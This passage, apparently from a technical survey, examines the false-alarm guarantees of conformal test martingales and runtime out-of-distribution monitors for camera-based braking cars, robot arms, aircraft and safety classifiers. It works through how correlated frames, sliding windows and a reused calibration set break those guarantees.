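The false alarms show that the bets were not fair. If the bets had been fair, the $m/c$ bound for resetting statistics would apply to the VAE detector with $c = e^\tau$. At $N = 5$ and $\tau = 42$, the chance of any false alarm in all 108 episodes would be below one in 100 trillion, but two occurred. For the 20-frame window with $\tau = 16$, a similar calculation gives a chance below 0.2%, but one occurred. The thresholds worked because the search had adapted them to the data, and a different camera or road would need a new search.

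Several departures from the theory could be responsible, including the use of the same picture for several of the VAE's p-values, the correlation between frames, and the fixed calibration set. Cai and Koutsoukos cite a theorem that conformal p-values are independent and uniform when the calibration set grows, but their detectors rank every frame against the same 2,040 scores.

The missing "+1" in their p-value formula also allows p-values of zero, which make the mixture infinite. With 2,040 calibration scores, this should have happened on about seven of the roughly 15,000 ordinary frames in the test. The window detector raised at most two false alarms, so either these frames were bunched in one or two episodes or the software replaced zeros with a small positive number, a step Cai and Koutsoukos do not mention.

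The test shows that both scores respond to simulated rain within about a second. Each simulation ended at the alarm, so the test does not show whether a backup system could still have stopped the car.

### New scores, 2020 to 2022

The first successors kept the martingale and the CUSUM but changed the score. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) used a VAE that also predicts the quantity of interest, here the distance to the obstacle, so that the score could reflect the output as well as the image.

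Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, weighted each pixel's reconstruction error according to how much that pixel contributed to the distance estimate. An unweighted error counts every pixel equally, so a badly reconstructed roadside tree can make a frame look strange even if it has no influence on the estimate.

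Weighting helped the detector notice unfamiliar distances but also led to some false alarms. When the training data contained no obstacles between 15 and 45 metres away, the unweighted detector missed the unfamiliar distances in 11 to 14 of 50 episodes and the weighted one in 2 or 3. Both detected heavy rain every time. But the weighted detector raised false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 ordinary episodes, while the unweighted one raised none. The p-values tended to fall at the end of an ordinary approach, when the car in front filled more of the picture and more pixels carried weight. Cai and colleagues also concede that taking the output into account brought no significant improvement.

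An alarm is more useful if it indicates what has changed. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) used a β-VAE, whose training encourages separate parts of the code to respond to separate features of the scene. They scored the code rather than the reconstruction, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of chosen code variables from a standard normal distribution. They chose five of the 30 variables for the general alarm, one of which also served as a rain indicator and another as a brightness indicator.

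In simulated scenes, heavy rain and strong brightness each set off the general alarm and their own indicator, but not the other's. An unfamiliar road set off only the general alarm. Using five variables instead of 30 cut the run time from about 400 milliseconds to 74, just under the 77 milliseconds between frames. The car was moving at only half a metre per second, and Ramakrishna and colleagues again tuned the thresholds on trial runs. Their CUSUM also sums the log wealth of overlapping 20-frame windows, so one strange frame can count 20 times.

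All these scores are computed from single frames. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each frame may look ordinary. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) therefore scored clips of 16 frames. They altered ordinary clips by doubling the speed, shuffling the frames, or reversing all or half of the clip, and trained a network to recognise which change, if any, they had made. The score is the network's error on this task. A frozen clip should score high because shuffling it makes no visible difference.

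CODiT restores the "+1" and replaces the martingale with Fisher's method. If $n$ p-values are independent and uniform, $-2\sum \log p_i$ has a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, so they can be combined into one p-value. In the driving tests, Kaur and colleagues used 20 p-values per clip, each from a randomly chosen alteration. There were only five alterations to choose from, so many of the 20 p-values must come from repeating an alteration on the same clip, and their independence is as doubtful as it was for the VAE's reconstructions. To keep the calibration clips independent, they took only one from each calibration drive, which left 13 scores and a smallest possible p-value of $1/14$.

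The paper states that its bound covers only a single clip. Extending the bound to a sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every clip, which is impractical, so the paper reuses the same sets. CODiT also tests each clip separately, so its false alarms accumulate over a long drive.

Kaur and colleagues retested the 2020 VAE detector on simulated drives to which they had added fog, snow or darkness. They report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar clip as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

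| Condition | VAE detector | β-VAE detector | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52% | 41% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53% | 98% | 97% |
| Night | 51% | 96% | 99% |

The VAE detector did hardly better than chance. The β-VAE detector did worse than chance in fog, tending to score foggy clips as slightly more ordinary than clear ones. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison and trained the detectors on their own footage, so it does not overturn the 2020 result for rain. But it suggests that success in one kind of bad weather is weak evidence of success in another.

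### Whole episodes as observations, 2022 to 2026

Correlation between frames matters less if a complete drive, or episode, counts as one observation. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) took this approach for aircraft that taxi along a runway repeatedly while the light changes or a camera degrades. They trained a classifier to predict which of two episodes is more recent. They paired each new episode with a random one from a held-back set of old episodes. Without a shift, the classifier is right half the time.

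A correct answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 13 episodes. Luo and colleagues report detection up to 11 times faster than with a conformal martingale, and a false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

That bound requires the answers to be independent, but their proof assumes only that they are exchangeable. The two coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time illustrate the difference. Each toss is heads with probability one half overall, but a gambler who keeps betting on heads grows rich if the coin is the 90% one. Reusing old episodes can create the same kind of dependence. Luo and colleagues also say that the method is for gradual change across episodes and should not trigger an intervention within one, which rules out using it for the emergency brake.

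For an alarm within an episode, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used a threshold that varies over time. They worked with robot arms that fold towels or put objects in place. In its simplest form, the method is:

1. Average the scores of some successful runs at each time step $t$ to get a normal profile $\mu_t$.
2. For each of a separate set of successful runs, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds the profile.
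3. Choose $h$ so that a new successful run would exceed the profile by more than $h$ with probability at most $\alpha$, by ranking these largest amounts.
4. During a new run, sound the alarm as soon as the score exceeds $\mu_t + h$.

Each run contributes one number to the ranking, so the frames within it can be correlated in any way. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance that a new run triggers any false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Such a bound over a fixed horizon would suit a seven-second braking manoeuvre. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ requires at least 99 calibration runs, however many frames each contains.

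Xu and colleagues' best score came from a network that converts an observation into random noise. The noise tends to be larger than usual when the observation is unfamiliar. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that samples 256 action plans at every step. When the best score was chosen for each task, balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rates for failures and successes) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

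On the real robots, the monitor sometimes flagged nearly all the successful runs too when the towel was crumpled or a new colour. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but nobody can collect such runs before an unforeseen shift.

Later robot monitors mostly kept the idea of ranking whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when two scores, one for what the robot observes and one for what it plans to do, cross their thresholds together. This caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a variant that caught them all. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) scores a graph of the objects in the scene. It omits the finite-sample correction to the quantile, the counterpart of the "+1", so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*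 (2026) warns that worn hardware and drifting sensors can make even whole runs differ from the calibration data.

Two monitors from 2025 raise alarms about danger instead of unfamiliarity. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* calibrates on sets of 50 simulated flights that ended unsafely. The p-value measures how well the current flight matches the unsafe ones, and the conformal guarantee limits missed alarms instead of false alarms.

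In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) begin with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the pole's mass, the motion became very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright on average, so a shift alarm would have been correct but useless. Their monitor for small racing cars instead predicts the car's path and sounds an alarm if a collision appears likely within a short horizon.

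To allow for prediction errors, Lin and colleagues put a margin around each forecast and adjust it with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success. Over time, the share of misses approaches the chosen level, even if the data keep shifting. This holds only for the long-run average, so misses can still cluster just after a sudden change.

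## Correlated inputs and sliding windows

A monitor that must react within seconds cannot shuffle its inputs, so neighbouring inputs are similar and their p-values are not independent. Many monitors use only a recent window of data, and the effect on the false-alarm guarantee depends on what the window contains. Calculations below without a cited source are worked examples, not published results.

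### How correlation causes false alarms

Suppose that the braking car's camera is so fast that each p-value occurs ten times in a row, and that these blocks of ten are independent of one another. Every p-value is still uniform when taken alone. Over one block, the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ multiplies the wealth by

$$\left(0.5\,p^{-0.5}\right)^{10} = \frac{p^{-5}}{1024}.$$

A gambler who starts the block with one unit finishes it with more than 20 if $p$ is below about 0.137. A threshold of 20 should keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but here the chance is 13.7% in the first half-second of ordinary driving alone. This happens because the bet is fair only on the first frame of a block, and the other nine frames repeat a number that has already appeared.

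The tenth root of the wealth gives a bound on the false-alarm probability for the whole stream. Each block multiplies this root by $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, a fair payoff, so Ville's inequality applies to the root. The wealth therefore reaches 20 with probability at most $20^{-1/10}$, or 74%. The exact probability, which accounts for overshoot, is 37%, compared with 2.5% for independent frames. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers the exact probability only to 32%. Restoring the 5% bound would require a threshold of $20^{10}$, about ten trillion.

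The resetting statistics have the same problem. A CUSUM threshold of 2,000 should give an average run length of at least 2,000 frames. But with blocks of ten, any block with $p$ below 0.055 sets off the alarm, so the average run length is at most 183 frames, or about nine seconds.

With a fixed power bet and uniform p-values, correlation does not make the wealth grow steadily in fine weather, although Cai and Koutsoukos expected it to. The average change in log wealth depends only on how often each p-value occurs, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is still $-0.193$ per frame. Correlation does make the swings around this downward trend much larger, and a large upward swing is enough to cause a false alarm. Steady growth requires something else, such as a whole drive that looks slightly unusual or a bet that adapts to the repeated p-values.

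Overlapping data can cause the same problem without any exact repeats. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and make a new forecast at every step. Each forecast's score combines its 96 errors, and consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. Han and colleagues proved that, even with independent noise and an oracle scorer, scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$ and the sequence is not exchangeable.

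They then simulated streams of 20,000 steps with no shift and ran a conformal test martingale with a growing calibration set. The martingale's wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when consecutive forecasts shared their noise. The exact counts depended on the random numbers used to break ties.

On five real data sets, the wealth reached 20 in all 180 runs. Han and colleagues then removed the overlap by scoring one step of the forecast at a time. Between 21 and 90 of 90 runs still reached 20, depending on the step, so overlap was not the only cause. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real series also contain genuine changes.

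If the scoring function is still being learned during monitoring, the scores can drift even when the data distribution doesn't change. In another simulation, the noise was independent and its distribution was fixed, but the scorer divided each error by an estimate of the noise level that had not yet converged. The average score rose from 90 to 96, so new scores looked unusual compared with earlier ones, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. With the estimate held fixed, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs did. Letting the estimate settle for 2,000 steps before starting the monitor also removed the alarms. This is a practical reason to freeze the scoring function before monitoring starts.

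### Is a short window exchangeable?

Cai and Koutsoukos chose a short window, assuming that the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes, so that the frames in the window are approximately exchangeable.

The p-values are independent only if the frames in the window are exchangeable with the calibration data as well as with each other. Ten copies of one frame are exchangeable with each other, since swapping them changes nothing, but not with the calibration data, and they give the ten equal p-values of the earlier example. A higher frame rate strengthens the dependence between p-values because neighbouring frames become more alike.

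Real frames fall between independence and exact repetition. In one setting, Cai and Koutsoukos used a 20-frame window and raised an alarm when the log of the mixture passed 16. If p-values repeated in blocks of 20, any block with $p$ below 0.051 would trigger the alarm, and about a third of ordinary seven-second approaches would contain such a block. The detector raised one false alarm in 108 ordinary approaches, a rate far below a third but higher than independent p-values would explain.

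### Thinning the stream

The simplest remedy is to keep only observations that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. In the forecasting simulation, forecasts made 96 steps apart share no target values. If the scorer uses the true model, keeping every 96th score therefore makes the scores independent, and Ville's inequality applies again. The martingale reached 20 on only 0.9% of the thinned sequences, compared with 73.5% of unthinned stretches of the same length, so shorter length alone does not explain the lack of alarms.

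On the real series, thinning lowered the proportion from between 63% and 67% to between 3% and 4%, but no proof covers this case. The right spacing is also hard to know. In the electricity data, the correlation fell with distance, then rose again at about 168 steps because electricity use has a weekly cycle. When Han and colleagues ran a live monitor on every 96th score, it still raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 runs on unaltered data, down from all 45. That monitor used a sliding calibration window, so it had no proven bound even without the thinning.

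Thinning delays an alarm that needs to be fast. In the earlier rain example, the gambler needed about 13 independent observations on average to detect the rain. If ten neighbouring frames carry no more information than one, detection takes about 130 frames, or 6.5 seconds of a seven-second braking manoeuvre.

Luo and colleagues thinned much further in their work on taxiing aircraft, taking one random image from each run of about 30, because several strange images from the same run may be no stronger evidence than one. In 300 trials without a shift, using a threshold of 100, their detector and a conformal martingale each raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.7%.

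The conformal martingale received one observation per taxi run and was slow to detect change when its score was the distance to the nearest earlier image. As daylight gradually turned to night, it needed 161 runs on average and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Measuring the distance between neural network features instead cut the average to 37 runs and the misses to one.

### Scoring whole segments

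Another remedy is to treat a whole segment as one observation, so that correlation within it no longer matters. CODiT does this with clips. Because clips from the same drive can still resemble each other, it uses only one calibration clip per drive.

Kaur and colleagues also tried using every overlapping clip, which turned 34 calibration drives into about 862 scores. Averaged over five random splits of the drives, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal rate at ten levels from 5% to 50%. The rate can still vary considerably from one calibration set to another. If all the clips from a drive were alike, the 862 scores would provide only as much information as 34 independent ones. At a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate would then have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with one point for 862 independent scores.

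Longer segments make independence more plausible but delay the alarm. If each observation is a complete drive, its p-value can't be computed until the drive ends. The robot monitors that rank whole runs avoid this delay, but their guarantee covers a single run, not an endless series of runs.

### A window over the p-values being multiplied

Windows are also useful for reasons other than correlation. A test martingale loses most of its wealth over a long run of ordinary observations, and a window discards the old losing bets. The effect on false alarms depends on whether the window limits the p-values used to compute the wealth, the calibration scores, or the past p-values that guide the next bet. The discussion from here on assumes that ordinary observations are independent draws from one distribution, to separate the effect of the window from that of correlation.

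With a window over the last $N$ p-values, the monitor computes

$$W_n = \prod_{i=n-N+1}^{n} g(p_i) = \frac{M_n}{M_{n-N}}$$

and sounds the alarm when $W_n$ reaches $c$. Suppose that the calibration set grows, so that the p-values are independent and uniform. The chance that any particular window reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, but the stream contains endlessly many windows, and Ville's inequality no longer covers all of them. With the power bet at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a window of ten p-values reaches 20 with probability 0.54%. Even if the monitor checked only windows that do not overlap, it would raise a false alarm after about 1,800 observations on average.

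A bound on the average run length still holds. The ratio $M_n/M_{n-N}$ is the wealth of the gambler who started betting $N$ observations ago, so it is one term of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. The other terms are never negative, so the window product cannot reach $c$ before the sum does. The sum's average run length is at least $c$ by the proof for the resetting statistics, so the window product's is too. Likewise, the chance of a false alarm within $m$ observations is at most $m/c$. Both bounds also hold for a window of the simple mixture, in which each new gambler starts with a fresh set of accounts.

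A short window reduces the test's power. In the rain example the log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.307 per observation, so ten observations yield about 3.1, while a threshold of $c = 10{,}000$ requires 9.2. A ten-observation window that lies entirely in the rain reaches the threshold by chance only 4% of the time. The average gain reaches 9.2 only when the window holds at least 30 observations. The Simple Jumper cannot reach 10,000 in a window of fewer than 23 observations.

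The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic has the same guarantee as the window at the same threshold and never triggers an alarm later. So there is little reason to prefer a fixed-length window when the p-values are independent.

A compromise is to run several recently started martingales at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies this to classifiers that flag harmful prompts sent to a language model. The method starts a new martingale at every step, keeps the 50 most recent, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. Adding up their separate false-alarm probabilities gives a bound of 5%, but only over 50 steps, because new martingales keep replacing the old ones.

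For each of four classifiers, at most 1% of 200 test streams without a shift triggered a false alarm. However, Leong drew these streams from the same 500 scores used for calibration, so the result is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate on fresh data. The 50-step bound also assumes that reusing a fixed calibration set does no harm, which Leong did not prove.

Leong also tested a monitor that compares the distribution of the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference distribution. No theorem limits its false alarms over a whole stream, so Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, aiming for a false alarm in about 3% of streams. The measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the threshold. Setting a threshold this way can account for correlation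 only if the calibration streams resemble the real ones in length and content.

Overlapping windows can also make evidence look stronger than it is. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a monitor for prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules. The monitor averages the evidence over each window and sounds the alarm only if several successive averages are high. The paper's false-alarm bound accounts for the overlap by counting how many windows contain each observation and adding up the squares of these counts.

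Three windows of ten, each shifted by one observation, contain 12 distinct observations. Squaring the number of times each one appears and adding the results gives 82. By this measure, the overlapping windows are equivalent to $30^2/82$, or about 11, independent observations, compared with 30 for three separate windows. The paper also warns that choosing the alarm level on validation data does not by itself guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

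### A window over the calibration scores

A sliding calibration set contains only the $m$ most recent scores, so the monitor can adapt when normal behaviour changes slowly, for example with the seasons. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) used such a set and moved the training data along with it. Their detector was among the top three in a 2016 competition for detecting anomalies in data streams.

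For a sliding calibration set with fixed training data, Ishimtsev and colleagues give a guarantee for a single p-value. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration scores, an ordinary observation gets a p-value below $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $m = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 4.9%. They expected similar validity when the training data also move, but left open how to account for scores that come from different training windows.

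A martingale multiplies p-values, so it is not enough for each one to be valid on its own. The ranks in a sliding window are dependent even when the observations are independent. With the smallest possible window, $m = 1$, the monitor compares each score only with the one before it. Three successive scores can come in six equally likely orders. The second score is higher than the first in three of these orders, and the third is higher still in only one of those three. An increase is therefore followed by another increase with probability 1/3, whereas independent ranks would give 1/2.

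A gambler can exploit this by betting on reversals. The bet pays 1.5 if an increase follows a decrease or a decrease follows an increase, and 0.5 otherwise. It would be fair if the p-values were independent, but reversals happen two-thirds of the time. The average change in log wealth is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 0.5 \approx 0.039$$

per observation, with no shift at all. The wealth will eventually pass any threshold, and it typically reaches 20 after about 76 observations.

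Longer windows weaken the dependence but don't remove it. The $m$ scores in the window and the one that has just left divide the number line into $m+2$ gaps, and the next score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ignoring the departed score merges the two gaps on either side of it, so one of the $m+1$ possible ranks has probability $2/(m+2)$ and each of the others has probability $1/(m+2)$.

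A gambler can use past p-values to work out which rank is more likely. For $m = 250$, the best bet based on this information increases the natural log of the martingale by about 0.0015 per observation, so the martingale reaches 20 after about 2,000 observations.

An ordinary power bet does not target this pattern. Han and colleagues ran a monitor on independent scores, using a sliding set of 250 scores and the average of 19 power bets. It raised no alarms in 60 runs of 20,000 steps. A long window may therefore be harmless in practice with a simple bet, though Ville's inequality does not guarantee it.

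A sliding set also loses all its pre-shift scores once $m$ observations have arrived after a shift, and each new p-value is then uniform again. If the alarm has not sounded by then, it probably never will. If a growing set held 1,000 scores at the time of the shift, half of its scores would still be from before the shift after another 1,000 observations.

### A window used only to choose the next bet

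Volkhonskiy and colleagues use a third kind of window, estimating the density from only the last 100 p-values. This window affects the shape of the next bet, but the gambler still multiplies the payoffs from the whole stream, and the monitor still ranks each score against a growing calibration set. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, and Ville's inequality applies. The gambler can also change the window's length during the stream, as long as the choice depends only on past p-values.

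Volkhonskiy and colleagues report that a longer window usually delays the alarm. A very short window reacts sooner but gives a noisy estimate, which reduces the martingale's value when the data distribution isn't changing.

This kind of window is harmless only if the p-values are independent. If they are correlated, a gambler who follows recent p-values will learn to bet on the correlation. In the earlier example, where each p-value appears ten times in a row, suppose a bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5.5 if the next p-value falls in the same tenth of the interval as the last one, and by 0.5 otherwise. This bet is fair for independent p-values. With the repeats, it wins at least nine times in every ten, and the wealth typically grows by a factor of about three million every half-second, even in fine weather.

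The table compares the choices for an alarm at threshold $c$. Except in the row on sliding calibration sets, the calibration set grows.

| Choice | Guarantee without a shift | Condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all p-values | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most $1/c$ | Observations must be exchangeable |
| Multiply all p-values from correlated frames | None | False alarms can be frequent even at high thresholds |
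| Keep every $k$-th frame | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most $1/c$ | The frames kept must be exchangeable; evidence arrives $k$ times more slowly |
| Score whole segments | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most $1/c$ | Segments must be exchangeable; only one p-value per segment |
| Window over the p-values being multiplied | Average run length at least $c$; chance of a false alarm within $m$ observations at most $m/c$ | Observations must be exchangeable; a short window may never gather enough evidence |
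| Window over the calibration scores | Each p-value is valid on its own; no bound for the wealth | The monitor soon treats a shift as normal |
| Window over past p-values to choose the next bet | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most $1/c$ | Observations must be exchangeable; a long window adapts slowly |

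## Why reusing one calibration set breaks the proof, 2021 to 2026

A growing calibration set keeps the p-values independent, but after a shift it fills up with unfamiliar scores. A fixed calibration set, which Cai and Koutsoukos used for their braking car, excludes those scores. But every p-value then depends on the same calibration scores, so the p-values are no longer independent of one another, and the proof that wealth seldom grows without a shift fails. This happens even when the observations are independent, as they are in all the examples below.

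### Contamination

Contamination is the loss of evidence caused when post-shift scores enter a growing calibration set. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on simulated data in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They drew 100 calibration scores, then a stream of 300 more, from a standard normal distribution. After step 300 the mean rose from 0 to 1 and stayed there for 2,000 observations. Their test was two-sided, and their p-values measured the fraction of scores below the new one, so the shift made the p-values large.

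The average of the latest ten p-values jumped just after the shift, whether the calibration set grew or stayed fixed. With the fixed set it stayed high to the end, while with the growing set it drifted back towards 0.5, its level without a shift.

When the shift begins, the growing set holds 400 old scores. A score from the new distribution exceeds one from the old distribution with probability 0.76, so the p-values average about 0.76 at first. After 400 shifted observations, half the set is new and the calculated average has fallen to 0.63. After 2,000, it is 0.54.

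Contamination does more harm when the shift is weak. Take the straight-line bet $1 + c\,(p - 0.5)$ from the Simple Jumper. If the p-values have mean $0.5 + d$ for some small $d$, the log of the wealth grows by about

$$c\,d - \frac{c^2}{24}$$

per observation. The best choice is $c = 12d$, which gives $6d^2$. If the growing set held $m$ scores when the shift came, then $k$ observations later the deviation has shrunk from $d$ to $d\,m/(m+k)$. Adding up the gains over those $k$ observations gives roughly

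$$6d^2\,\frac{mk}{m+k},$$

which stays below $6d^2 m$ however long the shift lasts. All the evidence that this gambler can ever expect to collect is worth no more than $m$ uncontaminated observations.

Suppose the mean of the scores rises by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives $d = 0.056$. Without contamination, log wealth grows by an expected 0.019 per observation, and wealth reaches 20 after about 158 observations. With 1,000 pre-shift scores in a growing calibration set, it takes about 188. With only 100, the total expected gain in log wealth never exceeds 1.9, but a wealth of 20 requires 3.0, so the alarm sounds only if the gambler is lucky.

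*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) had already reported missed shifts in simulations where the class proportions changed. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, as the theory predicts, because such a stream contains no change. When the shift came a little later, a large fraction of the martingales still missed it. Only a few detected a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

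### Many p-values from one calibration set

A fixed calibration set defines a step function that converts each new score into a p-value, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates. Another calibration set would give a slightly different function, but the monitor applies the same one to every observation.

Bates and colleagues calculated that when two ordinary observations are ranked against the same $n$ calibration scores, the correlation between their p-values is exactly $1/(n+2)$. The correlation is the same after applying any one function, such as the logarithm, to both p-values. With the 2,040 calibration scores that Cai and Koutsoukos used, it is about 0.0005.

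This small correlation still matters in a long sum, because it makes the variance of a sum of $m$ terms $1 + (m-1)/(n+2)$ times as large as under independence. For $m = 3{,}000$ observations and $n = 1{,}000$ calibration scores, this factor is about 4, so the standard deviation roughly doubles.

Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's method, which CODiT uses to combine p-values, fails when the p-values share a calibration set. At a nominal error rate of 5% and with three new observations per calibration score, the true error rate approaches 20.5% as the numbers of observations and scores grow. As the number of observations per score increases, the true error rate tends to 50%, because in the limit the result depends only on whether the calibration scores happened to be low or high. These figures are averages over calibration sets, and for the worst tenth of sets, with three observations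 per score, the true error rate is above 71.7%.

They also found a correction that restores the 5% rate for large batches. It divides the statistic's distance from its expected value by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the number of new observations per calibration score. But it applies to a single test on a batch of known size, whereas a monitor tests after every observation.

The guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure holds because the p-values have a strong form of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one ordinary observation makes large p-values for the others more likely.

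### The law of the next rank

The dependence is easiest to see with a single calibration score. That score and two new ones can come in six equally likely orders. Both new scores are above the calibration score in two of these orders, both are below it in two, and they are on opposite sides of it in the other two. The second new score therefore falls on the same side as the first with probability 2/3. If the ranks were independent, the probability would be 1/2.

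With a growing calibration set, the second new score has three possible ranks instead of two. The two ranks have $2 \times 3 = 6$ combinations, one for each equally likely order of the scores, so the combinations are also equally likely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas base their short proof of independence on this correspondence. A fixed set allows only $2 \times 2 = 4$ combinations, which cannot all be equally likely because six orders do not divide evenly among four combinations.

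Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derived the law for any number of calibration scores. Let $R_t$ be the numerator of the unrandomised p-value of the $t$-th observation, so that rank 1 means stranger than every calibration score. Let $N_{t-1,j}$ be the number of earlier observations in the stream that had rank $j$. Without a shift,

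$$\mathbb{P}(R_t = j \mid R_1, \dots, R_{t-1}) = \frac{1 + N_{t-1,j}}{n+t}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, n+1.$$

A counting argument proves this when no scores are tied. The $n$ calibration scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, one for each rank. The $t-1$ stream scores divide it further, into $n+t$ small gaps in all. Whatever order the earlier scores came in, the next score is equally likely to fall into any of the small gaps. The gap for rank $j$ contains $N_{t-1,j}$ stream scores, so it consists of $1 + N_{t-1,j}$ small gaps.

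The formula also describes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with $n+1$ balls, each a different colour. After each draw, the ball goes back in along with another of the same colour, so a colour that comes up early tends to keep coming up. With one calibration score there are two colours, one for new scores above it and one for new scores below it. After one score above the calibration score, the next is above it with probability 2/3. After two in a row the probability is 3/4, and after ten it is 11/12.

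Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, had already proved that p-values computed from a shared calibration set follow this urn model. They were studying the number of errors in a batch of predictions. Kuang and Xia restated the law as a forecast of the next rank, which a gambler can use directly, and built one of the corrected tests of 2026 on it.

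### How a gambler profits without a shift

Kuang and Xia's own proof uses a different argument, which shows where the dependence comes from. It assigns each of the $n+1$ gaps the probability $W_j$ that an ordinary score falls into it. These probabilities add up to 1 but vary from gap to gap because the calibration scores are random. Given the calibration set, each new observation has rank $j$ with probability $W_j$, independently of the others.

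For a fixed calibration set, the p-values are independent but not quite uniform. They become uniform when averaged over all calibration sets, but then they are no longer independent. Drawing a calibration set is like picking one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tossing it repeatedly. A gambler who watches enough tosses can work out which coin was picked.

The simplest bias to exploit is in the mean. As Liu and colleagues point out, the mean p-value for a given calibration set can differ from 1/2, and a gambler who bets on the direction of the difference grows richer with no shift at all. The difference $\delta$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12n}$ across calibration sets, or 0.0064 for 2,040 scores. The best straight-line bet gains about $6\delta^2$ per observation, and the average of this over calibration sets is

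$$6 \times \frac{1}{12n} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

For $n = 2{,}040$ that is 0.00025. At this rate, wealth reaches 20 after about 12,000 ordinary observations, or ten minutes at 20 frames a second. The number of observations needed varies a good deal between calibration sets, and for half of them it would be more than 27,000.

The gambler does not know $\delta$ at the start and loses some money while learning it, which raises the figure from 12,000 to about 17,000 even with the best possible learning. But a bet more flexible than a straight line can exploit many features of the calibration set instead of only one. The table gives the number of ordinary observations needed for the log of the wealth, averaged over calibration sets, to reach $\log 20$.

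| Bet, with 2,040 calibration scores | Bias known from the start | Bias learned from past p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12,000 | 17,000 |
| Histogram with ten bins | 1,400 | 3,300 |
| Separate payoff for each rank | 7 | 180 |

The histogram bet is Vovk's, with about 204 dummy p-values in each bin. The bet in the last row pays

$$\frac{(n+1)(1 + N_{t-1,j})}{n+t}$$

on rank $j$. It would be fair if every rank were equally likely each time. A rank that has occurred once before is in fact twice as likely as one that has not, and the bet pays twice as much on it. Among 180 ordinary observations, about 15 repeat an earlier rank, compared with 8 if the ranks were independent, and these extra repeats make the gambler's fortune in nine seconds of driving.

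Nobody would choose that bet to detect rain, but a density estimate with very narrow bell curves is similar, because it also bets on p-values near earlier ones. A plug-in martingale is therefore riskier than a simple bet when the calibration set is fixed. Any betting strategy that keeps learning about the bias will eventually raise a false alarm.

### Bets that do not learn

A fixed, aggressive bet usually loses capital even on a biased calibration set. With the power bet at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, log capital falls by an average of 0.193 per ordinary observation. With 2,040 calibration scores, the bias shifts that average with a standard deviation of only 0.011, so it practically never turns the loss into a gain.

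The straight line with $c = -1$ loses an average of 0.045 in log wealth per observation on uniform p-values. With only 100 calibration scores, this average varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.03, so about 7% of sets turn the loss into a gain. For those sets, wealth eventually passes any threshold, so the chance of a false alarm on an endless stream is at least about 7%, even with a threshold of a million.

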